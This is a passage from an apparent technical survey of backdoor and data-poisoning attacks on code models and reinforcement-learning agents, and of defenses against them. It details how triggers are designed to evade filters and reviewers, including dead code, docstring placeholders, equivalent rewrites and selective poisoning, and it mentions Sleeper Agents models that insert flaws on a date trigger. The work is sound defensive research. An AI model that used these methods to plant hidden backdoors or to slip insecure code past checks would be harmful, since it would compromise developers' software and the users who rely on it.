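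The results for textual perturbation are also odd. It lowered the ASR by 48.7 points for one attack, but the table lists a rise of 43 points for another. Replacing words might leave a trigger intact, but it is unlikely to make a backdoor that much stronger, so the figure may again reflect a wrong sign or a scoring problem. Lin and colleagues also used only the synonym version of the defense, which lacks the dictionary of look-alike characters, the part that most directly counters Rickrolling. Even a correct result therefore wouldn't be a fair test of the full method.

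## How can poisoned code be kept out of a code model's training?

Developers train code models largely on programs from public repositories, which anyone can contribute to. They can filter out suspicious programs before training, or change the training so that the model learns less from them. The best filter catches almost every simple trigger, but newer attacks disguise the trigger or need very few poisoned examples.

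### Models that judge code and models that write it

Models that judge code may look for defects, decide whether two functions do the same thing (clone detection), or find the functions that best match a search query. An attacker wants such a model to pass a defective function as safe or to rank a vulnerable one near the top of the search results. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes BadCode, an attack on code search in which a query containing a chosen word, such as "file", brings up functions that carry the trigger.

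Models that write code may also translate it into another language or repair it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, used backdoors that make such models produce either a database query that lets a user log in without the right password or a "repaired" program that never stops running. A model that summarises code can also mislead, for example by describing a dangerous function as one that safely loads a file.

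What counts as a low ASR depends on the kind of model. Defect detectors make many mistakes even without a backdoor. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, a clean detector had an ASR of 30.8%, so no filter could be expected to push the figure much lower. A clean model that writes code almost never produces the attacker's exact line, so its ASR should be close to zero.

### Triggers that leave the program working

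This harmless function adds the numbers from 1 to n:

```
int sum(int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) total += i;
    return total;
}
```

An attacker could turn it into a poisoned example with any of three small changes.

| Trigger | Change to the function |
|---|---|
| Dead code | Add `if (1 < 0) printf("fail");`, which never prints anything |
| Renamed variable | Change `total` to `total_rb` everywhere |
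| Equivalent rewriting | Change `i++` to `i = i + 1` |

A function with a trigger inserted still compiles and returns the same result, so testing it doesn't reveal the trigger. The trigger also has to be rare in ordinary code, or clean programs would set off the backdoor. These requirements limit the attacker's options, so the defender can use simple countermeasures such as stripping out dead code or giving all variables standard names before training.

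Comments and docstrings (the descriptions at the start of functions) escape these limits because they never run. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues exploited this in 2023 with the TrojanPuzzle attack. Earlier attacks had put the insecure line in working code, where a security scanner could find it. TrojanPuzzle puts the line in a docstring and leaves out its most suspicious word. In each poisoned file, a different random word fills the gap and also appears in the trigger text, so the model learns to copy a word from the trigger into the line. When a prompt's trigger contains the missing word, the model writes the complete insecure line, which never appeared in the training data. A developer could delete all comments, but that would remove examples that link descriptions to programs, which a model needs to write code on request.

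### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures, a filter first developed for images, looks for poisoned examples inside a model trained on the suspect data. For each program x, the defender records the model's internal representation R(x), a list of numbers, and subtracts the average representation R̄. The defender then finds the direction v along which the results vary most and gives each program the score

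τ(x) = [(R(x) − R̄) · v]²

The defense discards the programs with the highest scores. This works if the gap the trigger creates between poisoned and clean programs is the largest source of variation. In code, other differences are often larger, so researchers usually combine the scores along the ten main directions of variation.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether those usual settings work well. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data of a model that summarises Python functions, using three kinds of trigger: fixed dead code, dead code that varied, and triggers from AFRAIDOOR, an attack that renames each program's variables to suit the target. Without a defense, all nine attacks had an ASR of 100%. Le and colleagues then tried 28 settings against each attack, varying the number of directions, the model that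 supplied the representations and the share of data removed.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the usual settings stopped all three attacks. The table shows the ASR after filtering at the higher poisoning rates.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual settings | Best settings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dead code | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Same dead code | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Varied dead code | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
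| Varied dead code | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues report better settings for six of the nine attacks, but their results show a lower attack success rate for only five. They also picked the best settings after seeing which ones worked, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

The number of directions mattered most at the lowest poisoning rate, 1%, where using one to three directions left an average ASR of 97.8% and using ten or more left 10.8%. A short calculation suggests that at this rate the poison adds too little variance to stand out. If a share ε of the programs is poisoned and the trigger moves their average representation a distance d, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. That is 0.09d² at a rate of 10% but only about 0.01d² at 1%, and ordinary differences, such as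 in function length, can easily add more. The trigger's direction may then rank twentieth by variance instead of first. Le and colleagues recommend using few directions at high poisoning rates, but the evidence for this is weak, since the averages at 5% and 10% differed by less than their margins of error.

They also found that the true positive rate is a poor guide to whether a filter works. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 programs are poisoned, and a filter removes 15,000 programs, including 9,000 of the poisoned ones. It has caught 90% of the poisoned programs, but 1,000 of the remaining 85,000, or about 1.2%, are still poisoned. In these tests, 1% was enough for an attack success rate of 100%. The share of the remaining data that is clean had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the filter's success, compared with 0.31 for the true positive rate. Researchers can use this share to compare filters,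 but a developer can't calculate it without already knowing which programs are poisoned.

### Tokens that make code less natural

Code is repetitive, so even a simple statistical model can predict much of it. KillBadCode, a filter by Sun and colleagues, uses an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the few tokens before it. The defender trains the model on a small set of clean programs, then looks for tokens in the suspect data whose removal makes the code more predictable.

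For example, the line `int total_rb = 0` splits into the tokens `int`, `total`, `_rb`, `=` and `0`. The n-gram model scores each token's surprise in bits, so a token with a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits. If the five tokens score 2, 3, 10, 6 and 2 bits, the average is 4.6 bits. The equals sign scores high because it never followed `_rb` in the model's training data. Without `_rb`, the equals sign follows `total` and scores only 1 bit. The remaining tokens then score 2, 3, 1 and 2 bits, an average of 2, so deleting `_rb` lowers the average by 2.6 bits.

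Clean programs also contain unusual names. In one program that Sun and colleagues examined, deleting the harmless token `hex` improved predictability more than deleting the trigger did. ONION, a similar filter for ordinary text, scores each example separately and so flags many harmless tokens. KillBadCode instead adds up each token's improvements over the whole dataset. For example, if deleting `_rb` improves predictability by 2.6 bits in each of 200 poisoned programs and deleting `hex` improves it by 3 bits in each of 20 programs, the totals are 520 bits for `_rb` and only 60 for `hex`. The defender then deletes every program that contains one of the tokens with the highest totals, because deleting only the tokens would leave the attacker's false labels in the data.

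Sun and colleagues tested five kinds of poisoning on four tasks, with 1% of the data poisoned in each test. KillBadCode caught all the poisoned programs, with an average false positive rate of 8.3%. In a dataset of 100,000 programs, it would remove all 1,000 poisoned ones and about 8,200 clean ones. This large loss of clean programs had little effect on the trained models. In one defect-detection test, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.2% to 33.5%, close to the clean model's 30.8%.

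Using a larger language model makes the filter worse. On one poisoned dataset, an n-gram model that considers four tokens at a time took 20 minutes and flagged 3.8% of the clean programs, while CodeLlama, a large model for code, took 21 hours and flagged 93% of them. Sun and colleagues explain that large models use the whole program as context, so a single strange token has little effect on their predictions.

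### Changing the training loss

Yang and colleagues' method, DeCE, keeps all the data but changes how the model learns from it. They observed that code models first learn the main patterns in their data and become sensitive to triggers later. The usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the training answer, makes this worse. If the model assigns a very low probability to the attacker's line, the loss on it is very large, and training pushes hard to reduce it.

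DeCE mixes the model's prediction with the training answer before calculating the loss. Leaving aside a second adjustment that makes the training answers slightly less certain, the loss becomes

−log [a · p + (1 − a)]

where a starts close to 1 and falls with each pass through the data. Early in training this is almost the usual loss. Once a has fallen to 0.95, the loss can't exceed 3.0, however unlikely the answer. For an answer with p = 0.001, the usual loss is 6.9, and the push on the model's score for that answer is about 50 times stronger than with DeCE. A model that has already learned how to write a login check therefore has little reason to learn the attacker's version.

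In Yang and colleagues' tests without a defense, the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely between models. When a single meaningless word was used to poison 5% of the requests, CodeT5 wrote the insecure query 97.0% of the time and CodeBERT 18.2%. With DeCE, they report ASRs of 0% and little change in clean performance. The 0% is plausible because a clean model would almost never write the attacker's line.

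DeCE depends on the model learning the trigger late, which doesn't always happen. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the loss on poisoned examples fell during the first few passes through the data. Triggers that the model learned faster were generally more effective, with a correlation of 0.84 on clone detection and 0.79 on defect detection. Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on image classifiers learning triggers early in the same way. Ye and colleagues measured this only in models that judge code, while Yang and colleagues worked mainly on models that write it, which may explain why their findings differ. Either way, an attacker who tries several triggers can choose one that the model learns before DeCE takes effect.

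### Rewriting code in an unusual style

Ye and colleagues' own attack replaces code with an equivalent form, such as changing `i++` to `i = i + 1`. The attacker measures how common each style is in a large public collection of code and picks one found in fewer than 10% of programs. In C, for example, `i = i + 1` occurs in 1.7% of programs. The attacker then rewrites every matching piece of code in the poisoned programs in that style. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) against CodeBERT was between 93% and 99.7% on four tasks.

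The table shows how many poisoned programs four detectors caught on average when 10% of the data was poisoned. Ye and colleagues used spectral signatures, activation clustering and two newer detectors, BadActs and DAN, all of which examine a model's internal activity.

| Trigger | CodeT5 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|
| AFRAIDOOR | 66.3% | 58.4% |
| Token added to names | 64.4% | 53.8% |
| Dead code | 52.1% | 62.0% |
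| Equivalent rewriting | 18.4% | 21.1% |

Even these low averages make some of the detectors look better than they are. On StarCoder, BadActs caught 2.4% of the rewritten programs and flagged 4.7% of the clean ones, so picking programs at random would have worked better. Two groups of ten participants with computer science backgrounds also struggled with the rewritten programs, finding only 42% and 50% of them, compared with 92% and 100% of the programs with dead code.

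KillBadCode wasn't among the detectors, but it would probably miss this trigger. Each token in `i = i + 1` is common, and deleting any one makes the line less natural. Even if KillBadCode flagged the plus sign, deleting every program that contains one would make the dataset unusable.

A developer can disrupt triggers by rewriting all the training code in one style, but the result depends on the style chosen. Ye and colleagues tested this on a trigger that moves the parts of a `for` loop to unusual places. Converting all `for` loops to another layout cut the attack success rate from 89.1% to 7.2%. Standardising a different feature of the code left it at 89.0%, and standardising on the attacker's own layout raised it to 99.2%. They also had ten large language models rewrite poisoned programs in a standard style. Depending on the model, this disrupted 48% to 77% of the triggers made by rewriting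 code into an equivalent form, compared with 78% to 100% of older triggers. Using language models to rewrite millions of programs would also be expensive.

### Names chosen to look ordinary

The AFRAIDOOR attack avoids a fixed trigger by picking new variable names for each program, such as `data` in place of `path`. The attacker needs a model similar to the victim's to choose these names, and the attack weakens when the two models are trained on different datasets. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents STAB, an attack designed to stay effective when the datasets differ.

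STAB trains the attacker's model to perform well even when its weights change slightly, which favours patterns that hold across many collections of code. It then chooses all the new names in a program together, whereas AFRAIDOOR picks them one at a time. In one test, both attacks had an ASR of about 77% when the attacker and the victim used the same collection. When the attacker used a different collection, AFRAIDOOR's ASR dropped to 64% while STAB's stayed at 77%.

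Chang and colleagues measured the share of poisoned programs that three filters caught at a poisoning rate of 5%. The ranges cover two tasks and three datasets.

| Filter | Same dead code | AFRAIDOOR | STAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 16–39% | 2–11% | 1–5% |
| ONION | 19–46% | 4–16% | 2–7% |
| KillBadCode | 100% | 23–29% | 18–24% |

The F1 scores reported for KillBadCode against STAB imply that only 4% to 9% of the programs it removed were poisoned. Since 5% of all the programs were poisoned, KillBadCode did hardly better than deleting programs at random. After this filtering, STAB still had an average attack success rate of 73.2%.

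Results for spectral signatures vary widely between papers. Chang and colleagues found that the filter caught at most 11% of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned programs with CodeT5. Ye and colleagues report 82% with the same model, though on other tasks and at twice the poisoning rate. In Le and colleagues' tests at a 5% poisoning rate, the filter stopped AFRAIDOOR completely. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that the filter will work on another.

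### Fewer poisoned examples

Attackers can also make the poison harder to find by using less of it. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, keep the trigger the same and choose carefully which programs to put it in. They give each candidate program the score

| log p(target | program with trigger) − log p(target | program with trigger masked) |

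using a model that the attacker has briefly trained on poisoned data. A high score means that the trigger itself, and not something else in the program, is changing the model's answer. The attacker keeps the candidates with the highest scores, replaces the others and repeats the process ten times.

The table compares this selection with choosing programs at random.

| Task and trigger | Poisoned programs | ASR, clean model | ASR, random choice | ASR, selected |
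|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, dead code | 21 of 21,854 | 56.7% | 60.6% | 70.7% |
| Defect detection, renamed function | 21 of 21,854 | 63.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| Clone detection, renamed function | 56 of 80,000 | 8.0% | 22.7% | 77.5% |
| Code repair, dead code | 93 of 46,680 | About 0% | 57.8% | 84.8% |
| Code repair, renamed function | 93 of 46,680 | About 0% | 50.7% | 87.7% |

The defect-detection figures look alarming mainly because the clean model is so often wrong. The code-repair results are more worrying because almost all of the ASR comes from the backdoor. Each figure is uncertain because it averages three to five runs that often differed widely.

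Lee and colleagues tested no defenses, so there are no detection rates for this attack. They point out that the selected programs might be easier or harder to detect individually than random ones. Even if KillBadCode caught all 21 poisoned programs in the defect-detection data, at its average false positive rate it would also discard about 1,800 clean ones.

Larger datasets may not dilute the poison either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and making a model insert a working security flaw may take more poisoned documents.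 If the same holds for code, a filter shouldn't assume a fixed poisoning rate, because 250 documents are 0.025% of a million but 0.00025% of 100 million.

Both main filters would weaken as the dataset grew. For spectral signatures, the variance that the poison adds shrinks in proportion to its share of the data, and a rule that discards the top 10% of 100 million documents would throw away ten million to try to catch 250 poisoned ones. KillBadCode ranks tokens by their totals. With a fixed number of poisoned programs, the trigger's total stays the same while the totals of harmless but unusual tokens such as `hex` keep growing, so it eventually drops out of the top ranks. Ye and colleagues suggest also checking where code comes from and looking for unusual authors or submissions. That check doesn't depend on the poison's share of the data, but an attacker with only 250 documents to place could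 spread them over many accounts.

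## What can be done about a code model that is already backdoored?

Someone who downloads a trained code model can't filter its training data, and fine-tuning the model on clean data does little by itself to remove a backdoor. In *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoored defect and clone detectors on a set of clean programs 10% the size of the training set, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 92%.

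Backdoors also persist in larger models that write code. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. This behavior survived standard safety training. In 2026, Hu and colleagues found that backdoors planted through web text could survive the clean training that turned their models into agents. Since *Sleeper Agents*, researchers have developed methods that target the backdoor more directly, by recovering its trigger, cleaning the input or searching for the flaw the attacker wants.

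### Searching for a trigger made of tokens

EliBadCode, a defense by Sun and colleagues, applies trigger inversion to models that analyze code. It looks only for triggers in function and variable names. Names can't be changed gradually, so it searches by swapping whole tokens. It needs white-box access to the model and some clean programs.

The first step is to narrow the vocabulary. CodeBERT, one of the models tested, has 50,265 tokens, but only 15,838 of them can form part of a name in Java. For a trigger of five tokens, this cuts the number of combinations by a factor of about 320. Without this step, the search didn't find the backdoor and the ASR stayed at 100%.

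EliBadCode then masks each name in a program in turn and puts the candidate trigger in place of the one that affects the model's loss least. Replacing a more important name can change even a clean model's prediction, so a search there may find an ordinary adversarial example instead of the planted trigger, which works almost anywhere. Choosing the name this way cut the search from 52 passes to 25 but didn't change the final ASR.

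The search uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method first developed to find text that makes chatbots answer harmful requests. Suppose the defender suspects that the target label is "not defective". GCG starts with five random tokens and uses the gradient of the loss to list the 64 most promising replacements for each. It makes 64 candidates, each with one token replaced, runs the model on them and keeps the one that pushes the model most strongly towards "not defective". It repeats this for 100 rounds. EliBadCode runs the search for each label and looks for a label with an unusually low loss.

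The result may contain tokens unrelated to the backdoor, because the defender doesn't know how long the real trigger is. EliBadCode removes each token in turn and keeps only those whose removal changes the loss by more than 0.15. It then inserts the remaining tokens into a fifth of the clean programs, keeps the correct labels and fine-tunes the model's last layer. In one test, skipping the removal step lowered accuracy from 62.6% to 61.0%.

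The table shows the ASR before and after repair, averaged over three models.

| Attack | Trigger | Defect detection | Clone detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodePoisoner | Function renamed `testo_init` | 99.0% → 0.9% | 100% → 4.7% |
| BadCode | `rb` added to a name | 99.8% → 2.6% | 100% → 6.1% |
| AFRAIDOOR | Different names in each program | 95.9% → 10.3% | 94.4% → 15.1% |

Against BadCode, accuracy on defect detection fell by about 1.2 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives the loss as 0.01%, probably a fraction mislabeled as a percentage.) EliBadCode also worked on StarCoderBase-1B, a billion-parameter language model for code, where the ASR after repair was 2.9% for defect detection and 5.2% for clone detection. A ten-token trigger, twice as long as the search allows for, raised the ASR after repair only to 4.8% and 9.2%.

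The ASRs for defect detection are lower than they should be. Sun and colleagues count every defective function that the model passes as safe when the trigger is present, so a clean detector can score about 30% just by missing defects. The repaired models score below 3%, which suggests that they still respond to the trigger, but now by answering "defective". This mistake is safer than passing defective code, but a clean model wouldn't make it.

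Repair only partly worked in code search. The trigger moved functions from the middle of the results to about the top 10% before repair, and to about the top 25% after it.

It is also unclear how EliBadCode decides whether a model has a backdoor, because it uses the outlier test from Neural Cleanse, which can't flag anything when there are only two labels, as in defect and clone detection. Sun and colleagues report no false alarms, but they tested only six clean models.

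### Replacing the suspicious part of an input

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and remove the trigger from each program before the model processes it. *CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for triggers in names and dead code. It masks each name and statement in turn and records how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. In the paper's example, masking a line of dead code changed the confidence by 0.68 and reversed the answer, while masking any other statement had little effect. In a clean program, the model's confidence usually depends on several parts.

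CodePurify measures this difference with entropy. If Iᵢ is the change in confidence from masking part i, it computes

Pᵢ = exp(Iᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Iⱼ)  and  H = −Σᵢ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

The entropy H is high when the changes are similar and lower when one is much larger than the rest. If H is below a threshold, CodePurify treats the part with the largest change as the trigger. It masks that part and uses CodeBERT, which was trained to fill in missing tokens, to predict a replacement.

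The recommended threshold of 0.1 doesn't fit this formula. Each change in confidence lies between 0 and 1, so with two or more parts H cannot fall below about 0.58, and CodePurify would never flag anything. The actual program must rescale the entropy or define the threshold differently.

The table gives averages over four attacks and two poisoning rates. Clean performance is accuracy for the two detection tasks and BLEU (overlap with a reference answer) for code repair.

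| Task | Model | ASR before | ASR after | Clean performance, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 99.9% | 44.2% | −0.23 |
| Defect detection | CodeT5 | 99.1% | 4.3% | −0.98 |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 100% | 18.0% | −0.31 |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 100% | 16.9% | −1.49 |
| Code repair | CodeBERT | 99.5% | 2.4% | −0.15 |
| Code repair | CodeT5 | 99.0% | 2.6% | −0.14 |

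The 44.2% may be close to normal for a defect detector, so it is not necessarily a failure. Code repair is a clearer test, and CodePurify nearly eliminated the backdoor there.

The entropy test matters mainly for clean programs. When Mu and colleagues left it out and replaced the most influential part of every program, BLEU on code repair fell by 25% for CodeBERT and 32% for CodeT5. With the test, checking a program for defects took 0.21 seconds instead of 0.01.

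CodePurify replaces only one part of each program. An attacker could put two triggers in a program, either of which is enough to activate the backdoor, so that masking one changes almost nothing. AFRAIDOOR, which renames several variables, might cause a similar problem, but it wasn't among the attacks tested.

### Comparing two readings of a request

A backdoored code model can insert the attacker's flaw into a program that otherwise does what the user asked. Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, is an extreme case because nobody can patch a chip after manufacture. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that adds two lines to a design. The lines create a hidden register that copies one of the circuit's inputs, which could leak information, but the circuit still passes all its functional tests.

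The defense Semantic Consensus Decoding (SCD) assumes that the trigger is in wording that doesn't affect what the circuit should do. In one attack, for example, the trigger is the word "security" in a request for a "security Verilog module". A small language model first reduces the request to its functional requirements, so a request for clean code for a "security 8-bit synchronous counter" becomes "8-bit synchronous counter".

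The code model then reads both the full request and the shortened one. Before writing each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary under each reading. If these lists of scores are ℓ_full and ℓ_short, SCD uses

ℓ_short + exp(−βD) · (ℓ_full − ℓ_short)

where D is the root-mean-square difference between the lists and β is 1.5 by default. When the readings nearly agree, with D = 0.1, the full request keeps 86% of its extra influence. When they differ strongly, with D = 2, it keeps only 5%. SCD doesn't simply discard the full request, because harmless details in it can help the model write better code.

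Yang and colleagues tested three triggers on three 7-billion-parameter models. On a benchmark of 156 design tasks, SCD cut the average ASR from 89.2% to 2.2%. Having GPT-5 rewrite the requests cut it only to 23.9%, partly because GPT-5 may replace "security" with "secure", which can still activate the backdoor. On a second benchmark, the paper reports an ASR of 1.39% with SCD, but 2.57% at the default setting. The share of designs that passed their tests stayed about the same or rose.

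The paper also offers a proof that no attacker can get past SCD by making the trigger stronger. If a trigger shifts the scores by Δ and D is about equal to Δ, the remaining shift is Δ · exp(−βΔ), which can't exceed 1/(βe), or about 0.25. But D averages over the whole vocabulary, so it equals Δ only if the trigger shifts all the scores by a similar amount. If the trigger instead raises the score of one token by 10 in a vocabulary of 32,000, D is 10/√32,000, or about 0.06, and 92% of the shift remains. The bound therefore doesn't cover an attacker who trains the model to change only a few scores.

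An attacker could also hide the trigger in a functional requirement that the shortened request would keep, such as a request to handle one particular input value. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't test such an attack. They did test discarding the description and keeping only the list of the circuit's inputs and outputs. This reduced the ASR to zero, but it also reduced the share of correct designs from 45.9% to 17.1%.

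SCD might be harder to apply to ordinary software, where it is less clear which words in a request describe function. In a request for a "secure" login page, for instance, "secure" describes something the program must do.

### Scanning for the flaw the attacker wants

BAIT, a scanner for language models, searches for the target instead of the trigger. Given an ordinary prompt followed by the first token of the target, a backdoored model tends to write the rest of the target, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary and looks for one that leads to the same continuation after many prompts. The tests in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) used fixed target sentences, which suit this approach.

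BAIT works less well on code. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, found that it often mistook harmless code for a target, because many programs contain the same standard passages, such as a list of the months. It also missed real targets whose variable names or file names changed from one program to the next. Even when given the correct first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

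The scanner CodeScan compares the structure of the code a model generates. The defender names a kind of vulnerability and supplies unfinished programs in which it could occur. For a flaw that lets attackers run scripts in a visitor's browser, these might be web applications that are about to display a page. CodeScan adds each possible token to these programs and lets the code model continue them. It converts the results into syntax trees, which represent a program's structure, and ignores superficial differences such as names. If the same structure keeps appearing, a language model checks whether it contains the named vulnerability.

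Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models with up to 34 billion parameters, covering four attacks and three kinds of vulnerability. It classified over 97% of the models correctly and needs only black-box access. However, a model passes the scan if its backdoor produces a kind of flaw the defender didn't name. CodeScan also doesn't repair the models it flags.

### Checking the code that comes out

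A developer can run a security scanner on everything the model writes. This doesn't require knowing the trigger or having access to the model. The scanner also doesn't need to distinguish a planted flaw from an ordinary mistake, since the developer wants to fix both.

Scanners miss flaws that attackers have disguised. CodeBreaker, one of the attacks in the CodeScan tests, uses a language model to rewrite vulnerable code so that it works the same but is harder to recognise. According to Yan and colleagues, such code can get past five standard tools, including Semgrep and CodeQL, as well as detectors based on language models and human reviewers. Functional tests don't catch a flaw like the hidden register in Verilog, because the design does everything its specification requires. Yang and colleagues recommend running functional tests after SCD, then formal verification and checks designed for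 tampered hardware.

Checking the output also doesn't help when the model's job is to judge code. If a backdoored defect detector labels a dangerous function "safe", that label is the entire output, and the developer would need a second detector to notice the mistake.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Models trained on clean data can also respond to trigger-like patterns, which *Securing Code Understanding* calls natural backdoors. The June 2026 study used EliBadCode's search to look for them in 44 combinations of model and target. The strongest were in UniXcoder, another model that judges code. One pattern made it call 73.8% of defective functions safe, and another made it call 62.3% of safe functions defective. In models that summarised or repaired code, most patterns worked less than 10% of the time.

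Some of these patterns are ordinary words. In one code search for a function that reads credentials from a file, renaming a variable from `path` to `filename` moved an insecure result from sixth place to second. The word `filename` is unusually common in training examples described with the word "file", so the model had learned to associate them. Other patterns, such as `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, are odd combinations that a developer is unlikely to type. The researchers argue that these patterns are quite different from adversarial examples because they come from biases in the training data. Removing the most biased word from a pattern weakened it considerably, but the most biased words used alone were only slightly more effective than random ones, so the distinction is debatable.

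The table shows how often the patterns caused a wrong verdict in defect detection after each defense.

| Defense | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning the recovered patterns | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

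Activation clustering and KillBadCode remove poisoned data, so they do little when there is none. Unlearning worked much better, but the researchers tested it on the patterns they had already found. Their improved search, ScanNBT, records each pattern it finds and searches again without those tokens. It found a wider variety of patterns than EliBadCode in similar time, so a repair based on a single search probably leaves other patterns in place.

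Natural backdoors also make it harder to tell whether someone has tampered with a model. If a search finds a pattern that works 74% of the time in a clean model, finding an effective pattern isn't proof of an attack.

### How large were the models?

Most of these results come from models much smaller than those that developers now use. The largest model in the EliBadCode tests had a billion parameters. The study of natural backdoors searched models with up to 1.3 billion. For GPT-3.5, the researchers instead searched a model with 350 million parameters that they had trained to imitate it. Of the three patterns they transferred from this model, one worked on GPT-3.5, with an ASR of 12%. SCD's tests went up to 14 billion parameters and CodeScan's to 34 billion.

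Yan and colleagues list GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code as widely used coding tools. Companies mostly don't publish the sizes of the models behind such tools, but some open models have a trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest model CodeScan examined. In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models learned backdoors more reliably. Without a defense, the ASR rose from 78.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% at 14 billion, but SCD kept it below 5% on average at both sizes.

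Some defenses also need more access to the model than a customer may have. EliBadCode needs the model's weights, SCD has to change how the model picks each token, and CodePurify needs the model's confidence in its answers. A customer who can only send requests to a coding service and read the replies would have to use CodeScan or check the code that comes back.

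## How can a backdoored reinforcement-learning agent be found and repaired?

A classifier is right or wrong as soon as it answers, but an agent's bad move may do no harm until many steps later. A walking robot that shifts its weight the wrong way still takes a moment to fall. One odd action is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, and defenders look instead at the return, the total reward over an episode such as one game. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the return is

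r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

The attacker's target may also be a whole course of action, such as losing the game, and the trigger may be a series of moves by an opponent. Such a trigger is much harder to search for than a patch. In some of the games below, each of a humanoid robot's moves consists of 17 numbers, so a ten-move trigger has 170. The defender also doesn't know how many moves the trigger contains.

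### A patch and false rewards

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents that play Atari games. They stamped a 3-by-3-pixel patch on some of the screens the agents saw during training, and set the reward for those screens to +1 if the agent took a target action and −1 otherwise. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to make the agents take the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present.

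In the game Breakout, the backdoored agents lost a life after an average of 24 to 26 screens with the patch, while a clean agent lasted 723. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted at least as long as the clean one.

Kiourti and colleagues also made an untargeted version of their attack, which rewards random actions whenever the patch is present. Neural Cleanse, treating each of Breakout's four actions as a label, approximately recovered the patch for the targeted attack but failed on the untargeted one, which has no single action to search for. Activation clustering failed even when 10% of the examined screens had the patch, because the agent already chose the same action for different reasons on clean screens. A defender who found the poisoned states still couldn't retrain the agent like a classifier, because nobody has labelled the right action for each state.

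### An opponent's moves as the trigger

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) attacks agents in two-player games between simulated robots. The trigger is something the opponent does, such as standing still briefly, so the attacker needs no access to what the victim sees.

The attacker first trains a policy to lose quickly, by reversing the game's reward and adding a penalty for every step. The attacker then writes a program that plays to win until the trigger appears and plays to lose afterwards, records the program's games, and trains one network to imitate it. The network has a memory, so it can keep losing after the opponent resumes normal play. The losing policy has to be fast because this memory fades. In one race between humanoids, the losing policy lost in 54 steps on average, compared with 110 for an agent that stood still.

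The table shows the backdoored agents' win rates. In Run to Goal, two robots race to opposite finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, one robot blocks the other's way, and in Sumo each tries to make the other fall.

| Game | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
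| Sumo (humanoids) | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

In the humanoid race, the trigger lowered the agent's win rate by turning most games into draws. Its loss rate also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%.

Fine-tuning used 1,000 normal games. Training for longer made almost no difference, probably because the trigger rarely occurs in normal play, so the agent has little chance to unlearn its response.

### Training an opponent to find the trigger

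In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) search for the trigger with reinforcement learning. The defender trains an opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect agent's reward. The suspect agent's policy stays fixed, and the defender doesn't need to read its weights to run the search.

Each training game has two phases. The opponent first makes N moves, 40 for ants and 10 for humanoids. It then stays still for another 50 steps while the defender watches whether the suspect agent collapses. If R(t) is the suspect agent's reward at step t, the opponent learns to maximise

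−[R(0) + γR(1) + … + γᴺ⁻¹R(N − 1)] + γᴺB

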